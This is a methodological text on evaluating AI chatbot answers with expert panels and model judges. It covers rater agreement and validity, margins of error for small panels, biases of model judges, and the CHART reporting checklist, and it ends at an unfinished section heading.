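Raters trained on a faulty manual can agree and still be wrong. Their judgements then lack validity, which means they don't measure what the study is meant to measure.

Rossettini and colleagues' results illustrate the difference between agreement and validity. The two reviewers agreed almost equally well about ChatGPT-3.5's recommendations (0.85) and Perplexity's (0.84), but ChatGPT-3.5's recommendations matched clinical guidelines on 33% of the questions and Perplexity's on 67%. The reviewers' agreement helped establish what each chatbot had advised, but only the comparison with guidelines could show whether the advice was sound.

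The way researchers select raters can also produce agreement. Before joining the study by Lv and colleagues, each expert judged 20 practice pairs and had to match the researchers' own choices at least 80% of the time. The researchers added more such pairs to later batches and paused and retrained anyone whose match rate fell below 80%. They also reviewed batches with a kappa below 0.4. These checks catch careless raters. They may also exclude competent experts who disagree with the researchers about what makes a good report, so the final agreement partly reflects the researchers' preferences.

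A shared reference can have the same effect on factual judgements. In the postoperative study, the three physician reviewers compared the assistant's answers with reference answers that two senior physicians had written from clinical guidelines and hospital instructions. Physicians had also built the assistant's document collection from guidelines and hospital protocols. If both sets of sources left something out, the assistant could leave it out too, and the reviewers could agree perfectly while all missing the omission.

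When raters judge accuracy, giving them answers with known errors is a better test of their judgments than measuring how often they agree. A panel that finds nine of ten known errors gives better evidence than one whose members agree on everything but find four. A preference for long or short answers can't be checked against known errors, so for preferences, reporting how the panel divided is more informative.

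## What a small panel can and cannot show

Five experts may agree well about 40 questions, yet a study with other experts or other questions could still have a different result. The uncertainty comes from three places:

- Questions: the researchers asked 40 of the many questions they could have asked, and the model may happen to be good at those.
- Raters: five other qualified people might know different things or have different preferences.
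- Noise: the same rater might judge the same answer differently on another day.

Adding either questions or raters reduces noise, but more questions won't make the raters more typical of their profession, nor will more raters make the questions more typical of what people ask.

How uncertain a result is depends on the claim it is used to support. *New Report*, which the US standards agency NIST released in February 2026, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a test's questions from its accuracy on the wider range of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the test's questions without differing significantly on the wider range. Similarly, a win rate among sixteen law professors is more certain as a fact about those sixteen than as an estimate for law professors in general.

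### How averaging improves a score

Averaging several raters' scores makes them more reliable. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts the reliability of an average over k raters from the reliability r of one, which the single-rater intraclass correlation estimates:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k - 1) × r)

If one rater's reliability is 0.40, two raters together reach 0.57, three reach 0.67, five reach 0.77 and six reach 0.80. Each extra rater adds less than the one before. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025), a study of essay marking, also found that adding a second rater gave the largest gain.

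Researchers can use the formula to plan a panel. *PainterBench* (2026), a test of models' drawings, aimed for a reliability of at least 0.75. It had people rate 30 drawings in a pilot, estimated how well single raters agreed, and solved the formula for k. Using cautious bounds on the pilot estimates, it needed 12 ratings per drawing for creativity and 8 for whether people could recognise the subject.

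The formula assumes that raters make independent errors, so a larger panel does not correct a bias that its members share, such as a preference for long answers or ignorance of the altitude rule.

### Five raters and 200 votes

Suppose five raters each compare a model's answer with a human's on the same 40 questions, and the model wins 60% of the 200 votes. If the votes were independent, the standard error would be the square root of 0.6 × 0.4 / 200, or 3.5 percentage points. The 95% interval would then run from about 53% to 67%, and the model would seem to have a clear lead.

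But the votes are not independent. Five votes on one question tend to go the same way because they concern the same two answers, and 40 votes from one rater share that rater's preferences. Suppose differences between questions explain half of the variance in the votes and differences between raters explain a tenth. The design factor is the number by which this overlap multiplies the variance of the win rate:

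design factor = 1 + (5 - 1) × 0.5 + (40 - 1) × 0.1 = 6.9

The standard error grows by a factor of the square root of 6.9, to 9.1 points, and the interval widens to about 42% to 78%. The 200 votes contain as much information as 29 independent ones. Because the interval extends below 50%, raters in general might prefer the human answers.

A tenth of the variance sounds small, but it means that individual raters' long-run win rates for the model typically differ from the average by about 15 points. Five raters with win rates of 40%, 50%, 60%, 70% and 80% would have roughly that spread. Other designs give different margins of error under the same assumptions:

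| Design | Votes | Margin in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 5 raters, the same 40 questions | 200 | 18 |
| 5 raters, the same 80 questions | 400 | 16 |
| 10 raters, the same 40 questions | 400 | 15 |
| 5 raters, unlimited questions | unlimited | 14 |
| 20 raters, 10 different questions each | 200 | 9 |

With these five raters, the margin never falls below about 14 points. Twenty raters judging ten different questions each would halve the original margin with the same number of votes. But they would need to share a few questions, or nobody could measure their agreement.

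Even a margin of 14 points is optimistic, because it assumes the variance between raters is known. If researchers have to estimate that variance from the five raters, the usual small-sample correction raises the margin to about 19 points.

A five-person panel can establish a large lead if its members are consistent. Suppose the raters' individual win rates for the model are 75%, 78%, 80%, 82% and 85%. Treating these as five data points gives an average of 80% and, with a small-sample correction, an interval of about 75% to 85%. The interval includes uncertainty from the choice of raters but not from the choice of the 40 questions they all judged.

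### When more questions don't help

Sadab and Sakhawat (2026), in *Two Emojis of Difference*, found this problem in their own data. Eight models summarised the emotion in Bangla sentences with emojis, and three fluent speakers rated every model's emojis for 290 sentences, giving 6,960 ratings in all. One rater's scores averaged 4.35 out of 5, while the others' averaged 2.86 and 3.31. The higher scores alone couldn't change the ranking, but the three raters also favoured different models.

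In a conventional test that compared the models over sentences, 19 of the 28 pairs of models differed significantly. When the researchers treated the three raters as a sample of possible raters, no pair differed significantly. Leaving out one rater changed the winner in two of three cases, and Claude 3 Haiku came first without one rater and last without another. Researchers with a small panel can repeat this check in minutes.

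Sadab and Sakhawat calculate that a reliable ranking would need 27 raters, and that with three raters no number of sentences would be enough. Twenty-seven is probably too few, because the models' average scores differed less than would be expected from the raters' disagreements alone. The standard estimate of the real differences between models is therefore zero. If that estimate is right, a larger panel could not rank the models reliably either.

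Choosing emojis is largely a matter of taste, so experts who check facts should do better than this. But the limit on what extra questions can achieve is general. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) derives the same limit for studies in which language models are the judges. If judges disagree about which system is better, only adding more judges reduces the resulting uncertainty.

### Mixed models and resampling

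Researchers don't have to guess how much of the variance comes from questions and raters. A mixed model estimates both from the votes. A simple version for pairwise comparisons is:

log-odds that the model wins = a + question effect + rater effect

Here, a is the model's advantage on a typical question with a typical rater. The question effect is positive when the model's answer is unusually good compared with the human one, and the rater effect is positive for a rater who tends to favour the model. The analysis treats both as random draws and estimates how widely they vary, so the interval around a accounts for questions and raters the study didn't include.

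An analysis of the scores needs an extra term for each rater's leaning towards each source, because these leanings disrupted the emoji ranking. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) applies a related method from educational testing that separates a rater's severity from the quality of the answer.

Researchers can also use the estimated variances to predict the margin of a larger study before paying for it. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends a small pilot for this purpose, although it deals mainly with automated evaluations. A pilot with five raters gives only a rough idea of how much raters vary, because the true standard deviation could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate.

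Resampling, also called bootstrapping, needs fewer assumptions. For the study with 200 votes, it works like this:

1. Draw 40 questions at random from the original 40, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Draw five raters from the original five in the same way.
3. Collect the votes that these raters cast on these questions, count a vote again each time its rater or question is repeated, and calculate the win rate.
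4. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the win rates is the interval.

A common mistake is to draw new raters for every question, as if each question had its own panel. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured the effect on 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had each rated for safety. They simulated two models, one whose ratings followed the human ones and another with some ratings changed at random, and tested whether the first did better. In one comparison with 5,000 ratings, the p-value was 0.019 when they drew raters separately for each conversation and 0.045 when they kept the same raters throughout. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the models were equal, so the mistake made the result look more certain than it was.

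Resampling can't make up for having too few experts. Five raters can form only 126 different resampled panels, and the part of the interval that reflects the choice of raters comes out about 11% too narrow.

### More raters or more questions?

With a budget for a fixed number of ratings, researchers must choose between covering more questions and having more raters judge each one. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, simulated this choice with data on matters such as whether a comment is toxic. They varied the numbers of items and ratings and checked how reliably each combination identified the better of two models.

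The best split between more items and more raters per item depended on the measure. If a model only had to match the majority's label, one rater per item usually worked best, because the money was better spent on new items. If it had to match the whole spread of opinion, more than ten raters per item were usually better. In the data on toxic comments, the majority measure needed 2,500 ratings with one per comment, while a measure of the spread needed 1,000 ratings with 120 per comment.

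Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary for a wider audience, conclude that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few. This doesn't mean every expert panel needs ten people, because the simulations concern opinions about offensive or unsafe text, and opinions on a question about boiling times don't vary in a way that needs the same measurement. The simulations also assume that ratings of different items are independent, whereas in a panel of five the same five people rate every item. When Pandita, Welty and colleagues accounted for this, the number of raters needed rose for several measures, in one case from 40 to 100 per conversation.

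If researchers only want an expert panel to show which source wins, it makes sense to hire as many raters as possible and give most questions to one or two raters each. They need more raters on the same questions if they suspect that experts disagree about what a good answer is.

### One expert in each field

In *Credible Without Credit*, an early study of ChatGPT, Peskoff and Stewart (2023) recruited ten experts from their personal networks, only one in each of ten fields from toxicology to ballroom dancing. Each expert wrote five common questions and five niche ones, then scored the answers from ChatGPT and YouChat, a chatbot built for search. The 200 answers averaged 4.5 out of 5 for coherence and 4.2 for conciseness. For accuracy, 111 answers got one of the top two marks and 38 got one of the bottom two.

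These systems are long out of date, but the design is still common. Each answer had only one rater, so the study could not measure agreement between raters. The linguist gave one answer 2 out of 5 for accuracy but noted that some linguists would agree with it. One of those linguists might have given it a 4. The neuroscientist judged an answer completely accurate even though neither she nor the researchers could find the journal article it cited. Another expert might have treated the missing article as an error.

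The design also can't separate differences between fields from differences between raters. If the toxicologist gave lower marks than the dancer, the chatbots may have been worse at toxicology, or the toxicologist may have been stricter. Two experts in each of five fields would have helped to tell these explanations apart. All ten experts could instead rate a few of the same general answers, which would show who marks harshly, at least outside their own field.

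Comparisons within each expert's own ratings, such as between common and niche questions, avoid this problem. Answers to niche questions scored only 0.16 points lower for accuracy, which surprised the researchers. Each expert decided what counted as niche, so the gap may be small partly because the niche questions were not very hard.

Peskoff and Stewart calculated their intervals by resampling whole experts, keeping each expert's ratings together, which is a sound choice. They also warn that their averages may change in a larger sample. Three of the ten experts would recommend ChatGPT for professional use. Even if the ten had been a random sample of experts, the true share could have been from about 7% to 65%.

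### Psychiatrists with different standards

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists scored the same 360 answers from four models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, on eight criteria. Their agreement was very low, even though they had practised together for 90 minutes and had a written description of every point on the scales. The intraclass correlation for a single rater ranged from 0.087, for whether an answer made the limits of an AI clear, to 0.295, for active listening.

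Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised the range of reliability to between 0.22 and 0.56. By the Spearman-Brown formula, reaching a reliability of 0.80 would take 16 psychiatrists for correctness and 42 for the limits of an AI.

Jafari and colleagues interviewed the psychiatrists and conclude that a larger panel wouldn't solve the problem, because each applied a coherent but different clinical philosophy. One psychiatrist rated 92% of the answers 2 out of 5 on how clearly they conveyed an AI's limits, explaining that only answers that explicitly reminded the user that they came from an AI deserved a high mark. Another was satisfied if an answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help, so an average of their marks matches neither standard.

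This disagreement looks easier to deal with than the researchers suggest. Raters could answer two narrower questions, whether the answer states that it comes from an AI and whether it suggests professional help. The psychiatrists would probably agree on both. They might still disagree about which matters more, but the developer could then see that choice and make it openly.

The interviews may also have made the psychiatrists seem more coherent than they were. The article describes every scale as running from 1 for the worst to 5 for the best, so the strictest psychiatrist's high scores for harm, including 4.73 for severity, should mean little harm. Yet the article interprets them as evidence that this person found the answers dangerous. Little harm is the more plausible reading, because all three psychiatrists averaged about 4 or higher on harm. The "strictest" psychiatrist would then have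 been the least worried about harm, which doesn't fit the philosophy that the article describes.

Low agreement is not inevitable in this field, since other recent panels have agreed more closely on some criteria. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians used a structured scheme to rate how chatbots handled suicide risk, and their agreement was about 0.77. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), four raters reached a single-rater correlation of 0.82 on how far a model had recognised the problem, but only 0.28 on how well it educated the user about mental health.

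Agreement figures from small panels can also be very uncertain. Two experts who judged emotional support in *What Users Cannot See* (2026) had a kappa of 0.40 on one criterion, with a 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.64.

### Who joins the panel

The intervals above assume that the raters resemble a random sample of the experts the claim is about, but few panels do. Colleagues and friends of the researchers often trained in the same places and may share their opinion of AI, so five of them can be less varied than five strangers. *Performance of a domain-specific large language model in answering patient questions* (2026) instead recruited raters by sending email flyers to academic psychiatry departments. This reaches people outside the researchers' circle but leaves out psychiatrists who don't work at universities. The psychiatrists most interested in AI are also probably more likely to reply.

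Raters sometimes have a stake in the study. In *There are significant differences among artificial intelligence large language models* (Álvarez-Martínez, Esteban and colleagues, 2025), the sixteen scientists on the panel were also co-authors. They scored five models' answers from 0 to 10 without knowing which model had written each set. Raters from outside the team would still have been safer, because co-authors benefit from a clear result.

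The questions are the larger weakness. Sixteen is a good number of experts, but they judged answers to only ten questions, all about extracting useful compounds from agricultural waste. Gemini averaged 7.73 and GPT-4o averaged 7.60. GPT-4o lost many of its marks on one question, where it failed to describe a specific case study. Another 1.3 points on that question would have made the two averages equal. More experts would have measured this failure more precisely, but would not have shown how often GPT-4o makes it.

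### What happens in a consensus meeting

Some panels discuss their disagreements and record a single verdict, as the two evaluators did in *MiraMind* (2025), which tests models' reasoning about mental health. Discussion can correct a simple oversight, but a senior or confident member may talk the others out of a correct judgement. Suppose the most junior of five experts is the only one who knows the altitude rule. If the professor speaks first and calls Answer C complete, the junior expert may say nothing, and the study will report a unanimous verdict.

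If the raters have already submitted independent ratings with written reasons, researchers can reduce this risk by circulating the reasons without names. The most senior member should speak last, and everyone should vote again in private. The agreed verdict counts as one judgement in the analysis, not five.

A separate adjudicator avoids the pressure of a meeting but gives one person a lot of influence. In *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026), two psychiatrists judged whether a patient's notes contained enough information for a diagnosis, and a third settled their disagreements. Most disagreements arose because one psychiatrist thought the notes were sufficient and the other didn't, so the third's view of how much information is enough decided most of the disputed cases.

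### Many criteria, few raters

A panel that rates three sources on eight criteria produces 24 pairwise comparisons. Even if the sources were all equally good, testing each comparison at the usual 5% threshold would give 1.2 significant differences on average. Researchers who then report only the significant criteria can easily mistake chance for a strength of one model.

The best protection against false positives is to choose one main criterion before collecting ratings and treat the others as exploratory. Researchers who need to test them all can use Holm's correction. With 24 tests, they compare the smallest p-value with 0.05/24, the next smallest with 0.05/23 and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

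Correcting for the number of tests doesn't correct for having few raters. In the emoji study, Holm's method reduced the number of significant differences between pairs of models from 19 to 13, but none was significant once Sadab and Sakhawat took the choice of raters into account. P-values corrected for the number of tests can therefore still be far too small.

### Errors too rare to see

Developers often want to know that a model almost never gives dangerous advice, but a small study can't show this. If a panel finds no serious errors in 60 answers, the true rate could still be nearly 5%. At a rate of 4.9%, the probability that all 60 answers are free of serious errors is 0.951⁶⁰, or about 5%. The upper limit on the true rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of answers. Ruling out a rate above 1% therefore takes about 300 answers without a serious error, and ruling out one above 0.1% takes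 about 3,000.

These must be answers to different questions. If five raters all read the same 60 answers, they make 300 judgements, but the limit is still 5%. The extra raters do help, since one may notice an error that the others missed. If the panel would catch only half of the serious errors, the true rate could be nearly 10% even though the panel found none.

A study can look for rare errors more efficiently by choosing questions the model is likely to get wrong, such as how to boil water at altitude or what dose to give a small child. The error rate then applies only to such questions, so a hundred answers without a serious error are reassuring but don't give an error rate for everyday use.

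### What a small panel does well

A small panel is much better at finding faults than at measuring how common they are. If a fault affects one answer in ten, an expert who can recognise it has a 96% chance of seeing at least one example in 30 answers. One confirmed example proves that the model can make the error, whatever the rest of the panel thinks.

Experts can also explain what went wrong. The toxicologist in Peskoff and Stewart's study reported that ChatGPT had listed causes for the opposite of the condition in the question, and the dancer noticed that YouChat had described the Viennese waltz instead of the waltz.

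Jafari and colleagues' interviews with three psychiatrists were useful in a similar way. They showed that the rating scheme didn't specify whether every answer should mention that it comes from an AI, and a researcher could rewrite that criterion before paying for a larger panel. Three psychiatrists are too few to show how many in their profession want that mention.

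## Using a model judge to extend a panel

A panel that can rate 40 answers can't rate the thousands a developer may produce while testing new versions of a model. Many researchers therefore have experts rate a sample and use a model judge for the rest. The procedure has four steps:

1. Experts rate a random sample of answers on each criterion, without seeing the judge's ratings.
2. The model judge rates the same answers from the same instructions.
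3. The researchers compare the two sets of ratings, one criterion at a time, using a standard they chose beforehand.
4. If the judge meets the standard on a criterion, it rates the remaining answers on that criterion. The experts keep the other criteria.

Testing each criterion separately matters because a judge can be good at one and poor at another. *PRIMEAPE* compared twelve model judges with people who had chosen between pairs of answers. The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 58.5 out of 100 for relevance but only 40.2 for naturalness. These are macro-F1 scores, which average how well a judge assigns each label, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

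Percentage agreement would hide poor judging on safety, because people rated 94.6% of the pairs as ties. Always answering "tie" would match people's ratings on nearly all the pairs, but its macro-F1 was only 39.4, and just four of the twelve judges scored higher.

### How close is close enough

The simplest test of a model judge is how often it matches the experts' majority vote. Researchers often compare this figure with how often two experts agree. That comparison favours the judge because a majority vote is less noisy than one expert's vote.

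Suppose three experts each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time and make independent errors. Any two of them will agree on 68% of answers (0.8² + 0.2²), while the majority of the three will be right about 90% of the time. A judge that is right 75% of the time will match that majority on about 70% of answers. Because 70% is higher than the 68% agreement between experts, the judge appears to beat them, although it is less accurate than each of them.

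Leaving out each expert in turn is fairer. The researchers set one expert aside, take the majority verdict of the others, and check whether the model judge or that expert matches it more often. This compares the judge and the expert with the same majority verdict on the same answers.

Neither test shows whether the experts agree with each other enough to serve as a reference. To check that, researchers need to set a minimum level of agreement before anyone rates an answer.

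A threshold for the judge can also be too easy to meet. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), three senior physicians checked an automated grader on 159 answers. The grader passed if its macro-F1 reached the lower quartile of the physicians' own scores, or if its 95% confidence interval included their average. With three physicians, the lower quartile normally falls between the lowest and middle scores, so a grader could pass while scoring lower than two of the three. The second condition is easier to meet with fewer answers, because a smaller sample gives a wider interval.

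### The Redpine evaluation

Dorm and Vesterbacka (2026), in *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science*, used all three kinds of test. Their company, Redpine, gives AI models access to scientific papers, and they tested whether this access improved answers to 179 biomedical questions. Each question came with two to four claims that a good answer had to state. Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether each answer stated a claim, contradicted it or didn't address it, and a second model, Jev, repeated the judging. Three experts with doctorates then labelled the answers to 22 of the questions, which gave 154 claims to compare.

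On claims where the experts had a majority view, Claude matched it 90% of the time and Jev 85%. Both judges also passed the alt-test, a leave-one-out test, for all three experts. The average kappa between a judge and an expert was 0.59 for Claude and 0.55 for Jev, compared with 0.48 between two experts.

The experts agreed with each other less than Dorm and Vesterbacka had required before the study began. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.53 for whether an answer stated a claim, against a minimum of 0.80, and 0.49 for the choice among all three labels, against a minimum of 0.667. The researchers therefore did not declare either judge adequate, and they note that the alt-test gets easier for a judge to pass as the experts disagree more. If they hadn't fixed the minimum values beforehand, they could easily have presented the judges' higher kappas as a success.

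Agreement also varied by field. Alpha was 0.75 for questions about sepsis, close to the minimum, but 0.23 for neuroimmunology and 0.20 for immunology, though the immunology figure is based on only 16 claims. A model judge might therefore be usable in some fields while experts in others still haven't agreed on a standard.

### Why matching a noisy panel doesn't prove superiority

Each kappa in the Redpine study measures agreement between two individual raters, so the kappas can be compared directly. But a judge can agree with the experts more than they agree with each other without being more accurate than they are.

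A model judge can agree with each of two experts more often than they agree with each other if its standard lies between theirs. Suppose a lenient expert finds that 80 of 100 claims are stated, and a strict one accepts only 60 of those 80. The experts agree on 80% of the claims. A judge that accepts those 60 and ten of the 20 that only the lenient expert accepted agrees with each expert on 90%. But if the strict expert is right, the judge has wrongly accepted ten claims.

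The judge may also make the same mistakes as the experts, such as overlooking the altitude rule for boiling water. Answers with known faults can expose these shared mistakes. For other answers, the experts can look up the facts where the judge disagreed with them, and in a few cases where everyone agreed.

### HealthBench, its successor and GDPval

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests models on health questions. Physicians wrote criteria for each question, such as whether the answer tells the user to call an ambulance, and an automated grader decides which criteria an answer meets. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench cases for Japan and compared the judgements of nine grader set-ups with those of physicians on the same answers.

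*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations. Experts took over an hour on average for each blinded comparison, so the researchers also built an automated grader from GPT-5.

| Study | Measure | Judge and experts | Two experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dorm and Vesterbacka | Average kappa | 0.55 to 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Hisada and colleagues | Balanced F1 | 0.795 to 0.851 | 0.756 |
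| Patwardhan and colleagues | Percentage agreement, with half credit when only one side calls a tie | 65.7% | 70.8% |

All nine graders in the Japanese study scored higher against the final labels than the physicians did against each other. The physicians' scores came from their original labels, before a group that included physicians settled the disagreements to produce the final ones. As in the calculation above, this difference favours the graders, and Hisada and colleagues also attribute part of the gap to it.

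The graders included recent models, and the strongest model was not the best grader. Qwen3.8-27B, a small model that researchers can run on their own computers, came first with its reasoning mode off, and GPT-6.1-Sol came last. Several other graders were too close to Qwen3.8-27B to rank reliably against it.

Even an accurate grader can't make up for a bad criterion. A machine translation of one HealthBench case about chest pain still required Brazilian emergency numbers, and none of 54 answers written for Japanese users met that criterion. When physicians changed the number to Japan's 119, 48 of the same answers met it. The grader also changed 7.3% of its verdicts when it graded the same answers a second time on unchanged criteria.

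In GDPval, the grader's agreement with experts was about five percentage points below the experts' agreement with one another. However, a grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50% under the half-credit rule. Counting only agreement above that level, the grader achieved about three quarters of what the experts did. It also fell further short on work by OpenAI's more capable models, perhaps because it was an OpenAI model too. Patwardhan and colleagues do not consider it a full substitute for experts.

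### From sixteen professors to 42,652 pairs

In a study by Salinas and colleagues, law professors preferred answers from two Google systems to their colleagues' answers. The researchers wanted to rank newer models without recruiting the professors again, so they tested Llama 4 Maverick as a judge on the 754 pairs of answers that the professors had already compared. For each professor, they took the majority vote of the others who had seen the same pair and counted how often the professor and the judge each matched it. They dropped pairs with no other votes or an even split. Llama did about as well as the professor who matched the majority most often.

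They then used Llama to judge 42,652 pairs. Every model ranked above the professors, with Claude Opus 4.7 first and ChatGPT 5.4 second. None of the ranked models came from Meta, Llama's developer, which removed one possible source of bias.

The validation supports the first result better than the second. The professors had chosen the Google systems' answers over their colleagues' in about three quarters of comparisons, so a judge could often agree with them just by recognising that the models' answers were better. Ranking Claude against ChatGPT requires finer distinctions. The researchers could have reported agreement separately for the pairs in which the professors compared the two Google systems, though that would still not test the judge on the style of newer models. They say they are confident in the broad pattern but not in the exact order of closely ranked systems.

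This uncertainty remains despite the large number of pairs. Llama produced all 42,652 verdicts, on the same 40 questions, so any preference peculiar to that model affects the whole ranking.

### Where judges depart from people

Jahan and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Scout on pairs from a collection of 1.3 million human preferences. Each judge picked the answer that people preferred 68% to 69% of the time. GPT-4o disagreed with people on 419 pairs and picked the longer answer in 248 of them. Gemini picked the longer answer in 248 of its 432 disagreements, and Llama in 232 of 431. About 70% of the pairs in the sample came from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where "preferred" means that an answer got more votes, so these disagreements are not departures from expert judgement.

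People also favour longer answers, so the fairest way to test model judges for length bias is to compare their choices with people's on the same pairs. In *PRIMEAPE*, model judges chose the longer answer 64.9% of the time and people chose it 60.2% of the time. For overall quality, the gap between model judges and people was close to zero when the two answers were similar in length, and grew to 9.1 percentage points when one was at least twice as long as the other.

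Some model judges don't favor longer answers. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five models 50 pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other and the right verdict was a tie. Llama 3.3 chose the longer answer more often than the shorter one, by 44 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so by 40 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash by 24. GPT-4o was nearly neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 preferred the shorter answer by 12 points. GPT-4o's apparent bias in the larger collection may therefore come partly from what the longer answers contained.

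Formatting had a stronger effect. In a subset of 30 pairs with identical content, two people chose the version with headings and bullet points 57% of the time on average. Four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time, and GPT-4o was again the exception.

Most of these judges date from 2024 or 2025, but newer ones also rank longer answers higher. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* reports this association in a test of eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The study's main aim was to measure self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers. Each model answered 620 questions from clinicians, then ranked all eight answers to each question without knowing which model had written each one.

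A model may rank its own answer first because that answer is the best. The researchers therefore compared the rank a model gave its own answer with the average rank that answer received from the other seven models. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the others did, by 1.22 places on average. The gap was 2.94 places for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its competitors' answers, but the other models also ranked its answers highly, so its gap was 0.97 places.

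Hiding the names did not prevent self-preference, and showing them reduced it by only 0.09 places. The judges may be responding to a familiar style or way of reasoning. Physicians had not finished reviewing the answers, so the study can't show whose rankings were closer to an expert's.

Using several model judges doesn't solve these problems if they make the same mistakes. In *PRIMEAPE*, the five best judges agreed with one another (kappa 0.46) more than with people (0.28). On 8.9% of the comparisons, all five gave the same verdict and people gave a different one. Their majority vote did no better than the best single judge.

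A model judge's explanation does little to guard against wrong verdicts. When a judge's verdict differed from the human one, people who read only the explanation could still tell which verdict it supported 87% of the time. The explanation is useful for finding out why a judge went wrong, but its coherence isn't evidence that the verdict is right.

### Dividing the work and checking it again

Experts should write the judge's criteria and lists of required points, decide which errors are serious, and label the answers that researchers use to test the judge. A model judge is most useful for narrow, repetitive checks, such as whether each of 5,000 answers states that water needs three minutes at a rolling boil above 2,000 metres. Experts can then review every answer that the judge marks as dangerous, plus a random sample of those it passes, to look for errors it missed.

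Researchers should also send experts any pair on which the judge's verdict changes when the two answers swap places. They can find these pairs by running every pair in both orders. Even Claude Sonnet 4, the most stable judge in *PRIMEAPE*, changed about 13% of its verdicts after a swap. Researchers should also choose a judge from a developer whose models they aren't comparing.

Experts' labels can correct the judge's results as well as test them. Suppose a judge labels 80% of 5,000 answers complete. On a random sample of 200 of those answers, the judge labels 82% complete and the experts label 74% complete. The judge's figure for the sample is 8 percentage points too high, so subtracting 8 points from 80% gives a better estimate for the whole set, 72%. Prediction-powered inference is based on this correction and also calculates how uncertain the corrected figure is.

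The correction depends heavily on which answers the experts label. In the Redpine study, by the judge's labels, access to the company's papers raised the share of required claims that were stated by 10.0 percentage points (interval 5.8 to 14.2). After correction with the experts' labels, the estimate was 15.5 points (interval -1.9 to 33.0). The corrected interval is so wide because the judge's labels showed no difference on 88 of the 179 questions, and the experts labelled only two of those 88. Researchers should have experts label many such questions.

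Passing the test qualifies a judge only for the kind of answers in the sample. If a new model writes longer answers, makes subtler errors or comes from the judge's own developer, the earlier agreement figure may no longer apply. The same is true if the provider updates the judge or the researchers reword its instructions. *PRIMEAPE* tried three versions of the instructions on 35 combinations of language and criterion. The same judge came first under all three versions in only four combinations.

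Researchers can keep some of the original expert-labelled answers to check a new version of the judge. Experts need to label a fresh sample for each major release of the model being judged, because the old labels don't cover the new model's answers.

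## Reporting a comparison and checking a published one

Readers can check a comparison only if they can see the questions, answers and ratings, and researchers often leave some of these out. Bologna and colleagues looked at 14 studies in which experts judged answers to medical questions, and found that only four reported how much the raters agreed. Only one, the early comparison of ChatGPT with physicians on Reddit, released its ratings. It didn't report agreement, but readers can calculate it from the ratings.

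### What a report should contain

Health researchers have had a reporting checklist, the Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool (CHART), since 2025. Huo, Collins and colleagues (2025) describe its development in *Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies*. They first reviewed 137 studies of chatbots' health advice and found that fewer than 40% reported basic facts such as the date of the queries or the number of chat sessions. Then 531 people voted on possible items, and a panel of 48 agreed on the final 12, which have 39 subitems. According to the EQUATOR Network, which catalogues reporting guidelines, six journals published CHART at the same time.

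The table lists what readers need in order to check a comparison, and whether CHART requires it.

| What to report | What readers can check with it | Required by CHART? |
|---|---|---|
| Every question, who wrote it and how the researchers chose it | Whether the questions resemble what people really ask | Yes |
| Exact prompts, model versions and query dates | Whether another team could repeat the test | Yes |
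| Human writers' expertise, time, sources and pay | Whether the human baseline is fair | No |
| Raters' number, expertise and recruitment | Whether they could judge the content, and whom they represent | Number and characteristics only |
| Rating instructions and the meaning of each score | What a high score rewards | Only as part of a general description of the evaluation |
| Blinding, and whether raters could guess the source | Whether opinions about a model could have affected scores | Blinding only |
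| Every answer and each rater's original ratings | Whether the results are correct | All answers, and where to find the study data |
| Agreement on each criterion | Which scores depend on who gave them | No |
| Intervals that account for repeated questions and raters | How certain the result is | Statistical methods only |

The biggest gap concerns agreement between raters. Raters who recognise the source of an answer can still agree, so agreement is a poor test of whether blinding worked. *Reporting guidelines for chatbot health advice studies* (2025), a companion article by the CHART Collaborative, nevertheless suggests measuring agreement as one way to show that it did.

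The companion article also defines the sample as the number of independent responses. Authors could take this to mean that five chatbots answering the same 15 questions give a sample of 75. CHART's flow diagram has separate spaces for the number of prompts and the number of responses, so a completed diagram shows the difference.

A study can meet every CHART requirement and still be weak, because CHART covers reporting rather than quality. The invented report in the companion article, for example, fully reports two weaknesses, that its authors weren't blinded and that they did not test whether the chatbot would give the same answers again. Readers still benefit from complete reporting, especially when a paper includes the completed checklist, as *Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information* does.

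### QUEST and the number of raters

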